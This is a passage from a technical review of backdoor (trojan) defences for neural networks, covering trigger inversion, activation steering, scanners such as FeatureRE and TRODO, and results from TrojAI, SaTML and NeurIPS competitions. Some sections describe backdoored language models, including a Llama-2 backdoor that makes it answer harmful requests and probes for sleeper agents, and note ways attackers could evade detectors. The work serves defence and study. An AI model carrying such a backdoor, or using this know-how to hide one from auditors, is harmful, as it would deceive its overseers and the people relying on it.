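$$Z = \frac{s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\text{standard deviation of the other scores},\ t)}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.3, the top class scores 6.0, the next scores 0.9, and the scores other than the top one have a standard deviation of 0.4. *Z* is (6.0 − 0.9) / 0.4, or about 12.8. The method treats anything above 3 as an outlier, so it would report a backdoor and name the top class as the target. Using *t* as the minimum denominator prevents division by zero when only one class has values above the threshold.

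WaNet and BPP were easy to detect, and WaNet was detectable across many choices of threshold and number of layers. SSBA was borderline, detectable in fewer settings. Patch triggers such as TrojanNN gave no clear sign, which fits the steering results, where patch information reached [CLS] later.

The scan takes about a minute per network and, unlike a linear classifier trained on weights, doesn't need example networks with and without backdoors. But a defender must choose the settings without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues discuss the score only for backdoored networks, so the rate of false alarms on clean ones is unclear. They expect an attacker who controls the training could get around the score fairly easily.

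### Replacing the unknown trigger

The steering and removal results all depend on a direction computed from the real trigger, which a buyer doesn't have. A buyer who had the trigger could retrain the network on triggered images with correct labels and wouldn't need the direction.

A reconstructed trigger can sometimes replace the real one. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) removes backdoors by arithmetic on a model's weights. In tests on image classification and captioning with the real trigger, it removed 99% of the backdoor on average and kept 96% of the clean accuracy. With reconstructed triggers in large models, it kept over 90% of clean accuracy. Using a reconstructed trigger brings back the difficulty of trigger inversion, because the repair starts from whatever pattern the search finds.

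In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025) use clean images to approximate the shift. They average each class's activations to get a prototype $P_c$. For a target class *t*, the vector $V_c = P_t - P_c$ points from class *c* towards the target. If class *c* is stop signs, adding a trigger to a stop sign should push its activations in roughly this direction. In PreActResNet18, a convolutional network, these vectors aligned well with the real shifts in the last group of layers.

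The defence briefly fine-tunes the network on a small clean sample. In addition to the usual loss, it penalises the cosine similarity between $V_c$ and the offset of an image's activations from their own prototype. For example, let the stop-sign prototype be (0, 0) and the target prototype (4, 0). A clean stop sign at (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71, so training reduces its shift towards the target. One at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0 and adds no penalty. The penalty should weaken features that move images towards the target, including those the trigger uses.

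The table gives some of the results. The figures for the first four triggers are averages over several datasets. The last three triggers are real objects in photographs of celebrities. Amula and colleagues say no earlier defence had dealt with such triggers.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.7% | 4.8% | 78.3% | 75.2% |
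| Trojan patch | 99.6% | 7.0% | 79.5% | 71.0% |
| Blended | 96.1% | 4.9% | 79.4% | 68.9% |
| WaNet | 90.4% | 0.9% | 84.0% | 81.8% |
| Sunglasses | 86.2% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1% | 2.4% | 78.4% | 86.5% |
| Face mask | 99.7% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

The defence works on very different triggers, but it often reduces clean accuracy much more than removing the true direction did in Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments. The networks and datasets differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch attacks still succeeded about 20% of the time after the repair.

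The basic version of the defence also needs the target class, which Neural Cleanse predicts. Amula and colleagues call that prediction reliable, which seems optimistic given how often Neural Cleanse fails on large or distributed triggers. They also offer a version that doesn't need the target. Neither version detects a backdoor, since a defender can compute a vector from one class to another in any clean network.

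### Attention heads in backdoored CLIP

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split CLIP's image representation into the contributions of each image patch, attention head and multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the small network that processes each token separately. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, especially in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected MLPs.

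This fits Karayalçin and colleagues' explanation of their layer pattern. Information about a sticker starts in a few tokens, and attention has to move it to the rest. If a trigger leaves a faint trace in each token, an MLP can detect it without attention.

In *C² ATTACK*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked at what individual heads represent. They trained one CLIP classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images and another on images with BadNets poison, then used an existing algorithm to find the five words that best described each of four heads. In the clean model, adding the trigger changed at most one of a head's five words. In the backdoored model, it changed all five words for two heads, four words for one head, and none for the other. Four heads are a small sample, and some of the words, such as "bathrooms" and "footboard", are odd for CIFAR-10. The comparison also requires the trigger and doesn't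 test whether the changed heads cause the wrong label.

*GARD* (2026), a defence for models like CLIP, doesn't need access to the attacker's trigger. It optimises a patch to change an image's representation as much as possible, and separately optimises a change spread over the whole image to do the same. The patch can look different from the trigger because it only has to expose places where the model is unusually sensitive.

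### Steering without the trigger in language models

Researchers have put more effort into methods that don't need the trigger for language models than for image models. When they do have the trigger, the results are similar to those for image models. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a vector from the 32 attention heads that contributed most to a backdoor, about 3% of the total. In a Llama-2 model with a backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests, adding the vector at one point raised the attack success rate without the trigger from 0% to 85.2%. Subtracting it lowered the rate with the trigger from 75.8% to 0.4%. With vectors built from random heads, the rate was 6.7% after addition and 71.4% after subtraction. The main results for vision transformers lack this useful control. For the same backdoor in a Qwen model, subtraction only lowered the rate from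 78.9% to 55.9%.

A direction that detects a trigger may not control the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to two of the models that Lasnier and colleagues studied, whose backdoors switch English text to French or German. Many features from attention and MLP layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Features from the residual stream gave much better control, at least for French. In one set of German runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, the best detector had an F1 score of 0.946, but the best steering attempt made only 7% of ordinary English prompts continue in German.

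*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found a similar split between detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between two averages. This supports using a mean difference for steering, although the study didn't involve backdoors or images.

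In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models without using the trigger. They took a direction from six general questions in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, an earlier Anthropic post about detecting when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones, while a direction built from the trigger did better. Anthropic had suggested that the signal in its own models might be so clear partly because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors.

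Other researchers learn a steering vector by optimisation. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* exposed a backdoor in a small model by starting from a single clean prompt and searching for vectors that strongly changed the model's later activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues found this kind of search too unreliable on their own models. They instead assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour, searched for vectors that produce it, and interpreted those vectors using sparse autoencoder features. In a blind test, one researcher worked out that a colleague's model responded to astrology combined with prophetic language. The method failed in more realistic cases. It found vectors that made a model warn people about bananas, but they gave no sign that the warning depended on peanut allergy. An image defender could face the same problem, because many vectors unrelated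 to a trigger can push a classifier towards a class.

A defender can also look for traces that poisoning leaves in the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get language models to reproduce memorised poison examples, but a classifier that outputs only labels can't reproduce them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts an original language model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and extracts the directions along which they changed most. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare the original and fine-tuned models neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Either comparison might work for an image model fine-tuned from a public one, but a network the attacker trained from scratch has no clean original for comparison.

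## Do internal methods find triggers that pixel methods miss?

FeatureRE detected far more warps and image-dependent triggers than K-Arm, which searches pixels, but that comparison comes from the paper that introduced FeatureRE. Wu and colleagues complain that papers on new methods often compare them with only a few older ones, on a few models and datasets. Tests of many methods on the same models are more informative, especially when run by people who didn't develop the methods. Results also depend on what each method is given, because starting from the trigger makes the task much easier than starting from the weights.

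### Twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They then tested whether interpretability tools, which help people understand what a network has learned, let people identify the triggers.

Four of the trojans used patches, such as a smiley emoji or a clownfish. The researchers varied each patch's colours, blurred its edges and pasted it at random positions. Another four used styles, with an algorithm redrawing the whole photograph in a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The last four used natural features, which are ordinary objects already in the photographs. For example, the researchers found photographs containing a fork and changed the label to "cicada" without altering any pixels.

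Each patch or style accounted for 1 in 3,000 training images, and each natural feature for about 1 in 1,500. The patches had attack success rates of 92 to 98%, the styles 82 to 100%, and the natural features only 31 to 43%. Planting all of them lowered the network's clean accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on 100 photographs that contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's true position, and compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and measures the change in the output, so it doesn't need the internal activations. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The results were poor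 for an easy version of the task, since every photograph contained the trigger.

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate pictures of whatever pushes the network towards a given class. In the main experiment, they gave the tools no triggered images. They told each tool the target class, and also the source class if the trojan worked on only one. Each tool made 100 pictures per trojan. A group of 100 people then looked at the ten that scored best in the tool's own search and picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method's pictures, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

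TABOR, the pixel search that extends Neural Cleanse, was among the least successful tools. The best ones adjusted an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, until its pictures worked as adversarial patches. This restricts the search to patches that look like objects or textures, which people recognise more easily than scattered pixels.

No tool helped people recognise the style triggers. The researchers had even changed TABOR's settings so that its patterns could cover the whole image.

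### Pictures of inner neurons

The same experiment included a fairly direct comparison between looking inside the network and looking at its output. Feature visualisation adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Casper and colleagues used it on the output neuron for the target class, and separately on ten neurons in the last hidden layer. The pictures from the hidden layer helped people less than those from the output neuron. They suggest that a trigger usually acts through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and that most of the hidden-layer pictures showed features unrelated to the trigger.

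The way they chose the inner neurons may also have contributed. They ran the network on clean photographs, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and kept the ten that raised the target class's score most. But a neuron that responds only to the trigger has an activation of about zero on a clean photograph, so doubling it has almost no effect. ABS avoids this problem because it sets each neuron to a range of values. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of choosing neurons than against internal methods in general.

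Comparing activations was also an unreliable way to find triggers. One of the nine tools, SNAFUE, makes synthetic adversarial patches, then searches a collection of 265,457 natural pictures for those that produce similar activations. In a separate test, the researchers added the four real patch triggers to the collection. SNAFUE placed the correct trigger among its top ten pictures for only two of the four trojans.

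### The SaTML 2024 competition

The researchers turned their benchmark into a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two challenges. The first was to beat the 49% record on the twelve known trojans, and the second was to identify, by any means, the triggers of four secret natural-feature trojans in the same network.

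The contest entry RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the known trojans. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth, according to *Challenges and Prizes*, the results page from MIT CSAIL, the lab that ran the contest. The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What it searches | Uses a clean classifier for comparison? | Secret triggers found |
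|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from an image generator | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Directions in activation space, one for each word | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | A pixel patch, which other models describe and redraw | No | 3 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | The pixels of a whole image | No | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural pictures with activations like those of synthetic patches | No | 1 of 4 |

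TextCAVs relies most directly on the network's internal activations. CLIP's text network turns a word such as "carrot" into a vector, and a trained linear layer converts that vector into a direction in the suspect network's activation space. TextCAVs then uses gradients to estimate how much the target class's score would rise if the activations moved in that direction. It does the same for an ordinary ImageNet classifier and ranks the words by the difference. If "carrot" raises the score for "drum" in the suspect network but not in the clean one, it is a likely trigger.

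RFLA-Gen2 found the same four triggers using patches and the network's predictions. It was also the only entry to compare the suspect network with a clean one. Five entries are too few to establish that this comparison explains its success, but subtracting a clean network's associations should help, because many ordinary features push a network towards "drum", and most of them do so in the clean network too.

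The secret triggers were fairly weak. The chair trigger worked on only 17.6% of images, but four of the five entries still found it. Style triggers remained too difficult to find. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues say that several methods can now help people find patches and natural features, but that styles are either very hard to interpret with current techniques or too hard for people to recognise.

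### Repairing networks in BackdoorBench

The contest depended on people recognising a picture, whereas BackdoorBench measures whether a defence stops the attack. Its 2025 journal version, by Wu and colleagues, reports 11,492 attack-defence pairings and covers four datasets and four network designs, including ViT-B/16.

One of its scores, the defence effectiveness rate, combines the fall in attack success with the loss of clean accuracy:

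$$\mathrm{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

Each Δ is the value before the defence minus the value after it. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 97% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91%, the score is (0.92 − 0.02 + 1) / 2, or 0.95. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5.

In the main comparison, on a convolutional network with 5% poisoning, most of the 16 defences scored well against BadNets patches. Most scored poorly on all four datasets against Blended, one of the oldest attacks, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image. The defences included Neural Cleanse, which searches pixels, and several that prune neurons, so access to the neurons was not generally enough to defend against Blended. Scores also fell on Tiny ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes.

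The ranking of defenses changed with the poisoning rate. ANP, which prunes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, did relatively well at all five rates from 0.1% to 10%, with a few exceptions. So did I-BAU, which retrains the network on adversarial images instead of pruning it. Neural Cleanse, which searches pixels, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons, both had trouble at intermediate rates, where attacks often survived better than at 10%. Results for EP and BNP, which identify suspicious neurons from the distribution of their activations, varied a lot between attacks. Pruning strength also had a large effect, so part of any ranking may come from the settings.

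Wu and colleagues also measured how clearly individual neurons respond to triggers. For each neuron, they took the images that activated it most and calculated the share that contained a trigger. In VGG19, the highest share in a layer was sometimes very low, even near the output. The attacks also tended to be less effective on VGG19. A scanner that looks for a single backdoor neuron has a weaker signal to detect in such a network.

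These scores measure how well a defence repairs a network, which it can do without finding the trigger. For example, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor without revealing anything about it.

Repair is harder in transformers. ANP, EP and BNP rely on batch normalisation layers, which are common in convolutional networks but absent from ViT-B/16. Karayalçin and colleagues report that defences designed for vision transformers, which look for unusual attention patterns, work well only against patches. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a newer method that may do better. It greatly reduced the success of nine standard attacks on both convolutional networks and transformers, with little or no loss of accuracy. The method widens the gap between the scores of the backdoor class and the other classes on clean images, so it too repairs the network without reconstructing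 the trigger.

### Scanners on the same networks

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared scanners that test whether a network has a backdoor. It also introduced TRODO, a scanner that changes pixels but doesn't try to reconstruct a trigger.

TRODO starts with images unlike those the network learned from, such as photographs it has distorted, rotated and partly pasted over. A ten-class network should give its top class a probability not far above 10% on these images. TRODO then changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability as much as possible. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that poisoning leaves "blind spots", where a backdoored network is confident about strange images, so the changes should raise its confidence more than a clean network's. If the average top probability rises from 15% to 90%, compared with 15%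 to 50% in a clean reference network, TRODO would probably report a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanners against eight kinds of attack, including patches, blends, warps and image-dependent triggers. For each dataset they used 160 clean and 160 backdoored networks, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. They repeated the test with adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes and so become more resistant to small pixel changes.

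Some scanners in the table have not been described yet. For each class, MM-BD searches for an input that makes the network prefer that class over all others by the largest possible margin, then checks whether any class has an unusually large margin. UMD reconstructs a trigger for each pair of classes and checks whether it works on other pairs. FreeEagle searches in the network's intermediate activations. The first two columns of results are averages over five datasets for attacks with a single target class, and the others are for networks from TrojAI.

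| Scanner | What it changes or searches | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TrojAI round 2 | TrojAI round 3 | TrojAI round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | Pixels | 65.0% | 54.2% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 82.0% |
| TABOR | Pixels | 60.2% | 46.6% | 56.2% | 60.8% | 58.3% |
| MM-BD | Pixels | 79.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| UMD | Pixels | 75.4% | 58.0% | 75.2% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
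| ABS | Neurons, then pixels | 63.1% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 70.8% | 76.3% |
| FreeEagle | Activations | 76.3% | 72.3% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| TRODO | Pixels, without reconstructing a trigger | 90.7% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 77.2% | 82.8% |

With ordinary training, access to activations gave no clear advantage. FreeEagle did better than K-Arm but slightly worse than MM-BD, and ABS was near the bottom. K-Arm beat ABS in all three TrojAI rounds in the table, and by about 20 points in the two earlier ones. K-Arm's developers reported around 90% in rounds 2 to 4, but they left out the networks with image filters.

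Internal methods did hold up better than the pixel searches on adversarially trained models. The four pixel searches lost between 11 and 17 points, while ABS lost less than 1 and FreeEagle lost 4. Searching pixels may be less effective on a network trained to resist small pixel changes, even if the backdoor still clearly affects its activations. But TRODO also changes pixels and lost only about 3 points, so not every pixel method has this weakness.

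Some of the other figures are hard to believe. ABS scored 30.4% on networks where each class has its own target, although Mirzaei and colleagues say they set its threshold to allow 5% false alarms. If half the networks were clean and half backdoored, a scanner with that threshold would score 47.5% even if it missed every backdoor. The older scanners may have raised far more false alarms than intended, which could also have affected their results on single-target attacks.

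For the scanners with usable results, accuracy was 8 to 11 points lower on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet18, a small convolutional network. TRODO fell from 90.7% to 82.8%, UMD from 75.4% to 67.3%, and MM-BD from 79.3% to 68.1%. K-Arm's figures for the transformer are almost identical to those for another convolutional network, which looks like a copying error. The comparison reports no results for ABS or FreeEagle on transformers and does not include FeatureRE, UNICORN or BAN at all. It therefore leaves out some of the strongest internal methods and provides no evidence on how internal methods perform on transformers.

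### Results by type of trigger

The next table combines these results with those from earlier sections. The percentages for K-Arm, ABS, FeatureRE and TRODO are the share of CIFAR-10 networks that each scanner correctly classified as clean or backdoored. The last column gives the attack success rate that remained in vision transformers after Karayalçin and colleagues removed the backdoor direction from the weights. "Untested" marks combinations for which these studies give no separate result.

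| Trigger | Pixel search (K-Arm) | Attribution maps | Single neurons (ABS) | Groups of activations (FeatureRE) | Confidence on strange images (TRODO) | Direction computed from the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | One of 16 methods consistently beat an edge detector | 95% | 98% | 93.5% | Below 5% |
| Blended | Untested | Pixel-level maps beat Grad-CAM (BackX) | Untested | Untested | 97.0% | Below 5% on CIFAR-10, but 53.9% in one CIFAR-100 network |
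| Warp | 73% | Untested | 78% | 93% | 100% | Below 5% |
| Differs by image | 55% | Pixel-level maps helped undo SSBA (BackX) | 58% | 95% | 92.3% | Below 5% |
| Semantic (ordinary objects) | Untested, but TABOR's pictures did not help people | Untested | With Ex-Ray, caught 5 of 5 and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| What the defender needs | Clean images | An image with the trigger | One clean image per class | About ten labelled images per class | A clean reference network and some clean images | The trigger |

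The columns come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The FeatureRE paper reports the figures for K-Arm, ABS and FeatureRE, and the TRODO paper reports those for TRODO. TRODO can work without clean images from the original task, but its average accuracy then falls from 90.7% to 79.4%.

The last column can't be compared with the others, because Karayalçin and colleagues started from the real trigger.

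### Why FeatureRE might do better

The pattern in the table fits the idea that internal methods find triggers with no compact pixel form. FeatureRE had no advantage over K-Arm on patches, but it led by 20 points on warps and 40 on image-dependent triggers. We would have less reason to expect the gap to vary this way with the type of trigger if FeatureRE were simply a better scanner, or if its developers had run K-Arm badly.

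But FeatureRE can also alter each image differently, which K-Arm can't. That flexibility alone might explain the improvement, and a search over images can have it without using activations. The best evidence on whether activations help is from UNICORN, whose reconstructed triggers worked much less often without its activation constraint. However, that experiment didn't measure how many backdoored networks the scanner identified.

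TRODO's results count against the stronger claim that detecting such backdoors requires internal methods. Its accuracy, averaged over five datasets, was about 90% for patches, warps and the image-dependent Input-Aware trigger. It apparently avoids K-Arm's weakness because it doesn't assume that the trigger is small or has a fixed shape. When its developers trained networks to evade it by hiding the rise in confidence, its accuracy on single-target backdoors fell only to between 85% and 87%.

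Extra information explains some of the successes of both pixel and internal methods. TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 both had a clean classifier for comparison, and they tied on the secret triggers, although only TextCAVs searched activations. FeatureRE needs correctly labelled images of every class. A fair test would give a flexible pixel search and an internal search the same clean images, computing time and networks, and people who had developed neither method would choose the settings.

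Even if TRODO detects a warp as reliably as FeatureRE, it reports only that the network probably has a backdoor, without identifying the target class or reconstructing the trigger. FeatureRE returns a suspected target class, a way of altering images that activates the backdoor, and a set of activations whose reversal nearly always disabled the planted trigger. This gives it an advantage over both K-Arm and TRODO for locating warps and image-dependent triggers in convolutional networks. Published tests don't yet show whether it has the same advantage for styles and ordinary objects.

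## What the trojan detection competitions measured

In a trojan detection competition, the organisers build the networks and keep the test set hidden. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the largest series, TrojAI, in 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the test server. According to Reese and colleagues, the test teams trained 19,264 networks for the programme, about half of them backdoored. The networks classified images, detected objects, processed text, played simple games or recognised malware. In most rounds, competitors had to estimate how likely each network was to have a backdoor, but didn't have to identify the trigger or where it acted.

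### How a round worked

The test team divided the networks for each round into three sets. Competitors received the training set, with labels showing which networks were backdoored. The leaderboard used a hidden test set, and the organisers kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. In round 4, the training set had 1,007 networks, and the test and holdout sets had 288 each.

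Competitors never saw the test networks, because the programme wanted automatic tools and researchers with access might have solved cases by hand. Instead, competitors submitted a program in a sealed software package, and the server ran it without an internet connection and collected a probability for each network. Teams could submit about twice a day. Time limits also ruled out slow scanners. In round 10 the limit was 10 minutes per network, so scanning all 144 test networks could still take 24 hours on one machine.

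For the early image rounds, the test team pasted traffic signs onto street photographs. Each trigger was either a coloured polygon or an Instagram-style colour filter. A network could have up to four triggers, some of which worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a network such a condition, the team also put the trigger on other signs and kept their correct labels.

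Ordinary mistakes can look like the effects of a backdoor, and these false alarms caused trouble throughout the programme. The test team therefore tried to use only accurate networks and, where practical, trained them to resist adversarial examples. The planted triggers worked almost every time, so the image rounds provide little evidence about unreliable backdoors, such as the chair trigger in the SaTML contest.

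### Scoring by cross-entropy and AUC

At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector outputs a probability *p* that a network is backdoored, its penalty is −ln(*p*) for a backdoored network and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. A detector that always outputs 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 per network. The penalty for an output of 0.9 is 0.11 if the network is backdoored and 2.3 if it is clean, and the penalty for an output of 0.999 on a clean network is 6.9. The target in the early rounds was about 0.345, half the penalty for always outputting 0.5.

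One or two confident mistakes could ruin a good score, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Without such adjustments, a detector from Indiana University had an average penalty of 6.19 in round 2, about nine times the penalty for always answering 0.5, even though it ranked networks better than chance.

The organisers later made AUC the main score. An AUC of 0.91 means that if we pick one backdoored and one clean network at random, the detector gives the backdoored one a higher probability of having a backdoor 91% of the time. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the networks, so it can be high even if all the detector's probabilities are too high.

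### Results by round

*Cassandra* (2020) presents a detector based on adversarial perturbations. The detector led round 0 in June 2020, with an AUC of 0.98 and a cross-entropy of 0.16. The best cross-entropies in the next four rounds were worse, between 0.30 and 0.32.

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in each later image round, with the same detector's cross-entropy.

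| Round | Task | Labelled training networks | Hidden test networks | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Classification | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2, August 2020 | Classification | 1,104 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3, December 2020 | Classification | 1,008 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 4, February 2021 | Classification | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
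| 11, September 2022 | Classification | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

The team that developed K-Arm and ODSCAN, led by Purdue University, produced most of these results. SRI International had the highest AUC in rounds 4 and 11.

The final report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the networks grew larger. The competitors helped write the report, so they were partly judging their own work, but round 13 supports the claim. That round mixed several datasets and network designs, and only the Purdue team's detectors met the programme analysts' standard for further study, which was an AUC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5.

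The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a network's weights without running it on any input. It is fast, but it works less well on large networks, where a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes instead of the large changes to individual weights that a small network needs. One team's weight-analysis detector had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on two game-playing rounds and a text round, but only 0.75 on the object detectors of round 13. Weight analysis also tends to need labelled networks of the same kind as the suspect one.

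Combining detectors helped. In round 3, the analysts trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams. The forest's cross-entropy on holdout networks was 0.148, and a version with five detectors scored 0.149. The best single submission scored 0.300 on the test set. Forests restricted to one team's detectors did worse, so the teams' detectors probably made somewhat different mistakes.

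### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

The analysts ran detectors from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks from the other two rounds. All three rounds involved classifying images, but most detectors did much worse outside their own round. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 and poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and SRI's round 4 detectors did not transfer well to the earlier rounds. The Purdue team improved most at transferring between rounds. None of its round 3 detectors worked well on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and reasonably on round 3.

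Transfer to a different kind of task was even harder. The general approach might carry over from images to text, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it.

Detectors also overfitted to the training networks within a round. Three early round 4 submissions from the Purdue team scored very well on the training networks but poorly on the hidden ones. The next submission did worse on the training networks but well enough on the hidden ones to reach the round's target. The analysts found no sign that teams had overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions, since scores on the test and holdout sets were similar.

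### Which networks were hard to classify

To find out what made a network difficult to classify, the analysts recorded which networks each detector classified correctly and trained decision trees to predict this from the network's properties, such as its number of classes and the kind of trigger. The trees predicted the detectors' results well, with F1 scores of 95 to 97% in the image rounds, so the analysts could measure how much each property affected the trees' predictions.

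The round 11 analysis covered 96 detectors from six teams. These correctly classified 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of networks with more. Accuracy on backdoored networks fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter. Filters were therefore easier to detect than polygons, although a search for a small patch should miss filters. Reese and colleagues say that competitors typically detected filters with surrogate models and used trigger inversion mainly for polygons.

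Accuracy varied more with the type of network for some teams than for others. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of ResNet-50 networks, 77% of vision transformers and 67% of MobileNets, which are small convolutional networks. SRI's two detectors correctly classified 83 to 84% of networks in both convolutional designs, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, and 76% of transformers.

In round 4, backdoors were harder to detect when a high share of the training images carried the trigger. That share shifted detection accuracy by about 8 percentage points. The analysts suggest that a single, consistent trigger disturbs the network less than a rare one. That seems possible but is hard to test with about 300 networks from a design space of 900 million possible combinations. Some findings also reversed between rounds. In round 4, backdoored networks were harder to detect if they were less accurate,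 but in round 11 the more accurate ones were harder to detect.

### A linear classifier on the weights

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most successful entries, which did not run the suspect network. The method treats a network as a list of weights and learns from labelled networks which weights tend to be higher or lower when there is a backdoor.

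In these rounds, networks of the same design usually started from the same public model, which the test team then trained further. The method subtracts the public model's weights from each network's weights, leaving only the changes, and divides the values in each block of weights by their standard deviation. It keeps the 25 blocks that best separate clean from backdoored networks, and then the 1,000 individual weights that do so best.

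Suppose one weight changed by 0.01, −0.02 and 0.03 in three clean networks, and by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06 in three backdoored ones. If we pair each backdoored network with each clean one, the backdoored network has the larger change in eight of the nine pairs, so this weight alone has an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89, as a detector. A weight with an AUC of 0.11 would be equally useful, because its change is usually smaller in backdoored networks. The method discards weights with AUCs near 0.5.

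A logistic regression then multiplies each remaining weight by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. On the hidden networks, this simple procedure had an AUC of 0.96 in round 10, level with the best competitor, and 0.99 in round 11, where the best competitor had 0.96.

In round 13 its AUC was 0.52, close to chance. That round's training and test networks differed in distribution and in triggers. The best competing method, a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93. Trigger inversion tests the suspect network directly, so it relies less on the other networks being made the same way.

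Huster and colleagues showed that a new trigger does not always defeat the linear method. They trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. A classifier trained on networks with only one kind of trigger detected networks with the other kind. Depending on which trigger was used in training, its AUC was 0.97 or 0.99 for convolutional networks and 0.83 or 1.00 for a simpler design. The same researchers trained all the networks on the same pictures, so these results may not hold for an attacker who uses other data and settings.

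It isn't clear what the classifier detects. In the round 11 ResNets, average weight size was no better than chance at separating clean from backdoored networks, even though backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. But a random forest that used the size of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time. The researchers say they have no strong justification for why these features work.

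### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, had separate tracks for detecting backdoored networks, identifying their targets and triggers, and planting backdoors that are hard to detect. It covered four image-classification tasks, with 250 labelled networks for each, half of them backdoored.

The organisers trained these networks from random starting weights, which makes them hard to compare weight by weight because the units within a layer have no fixed order. Two units with incoming weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one network may have 0.1 and 0.9 in another that computes the same function. Huster and colleagues made the weights comparable by sorting them within each block, which turns both lists into (0.1, 0.9) but loses information about which units connect to which.

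| Images | Network | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

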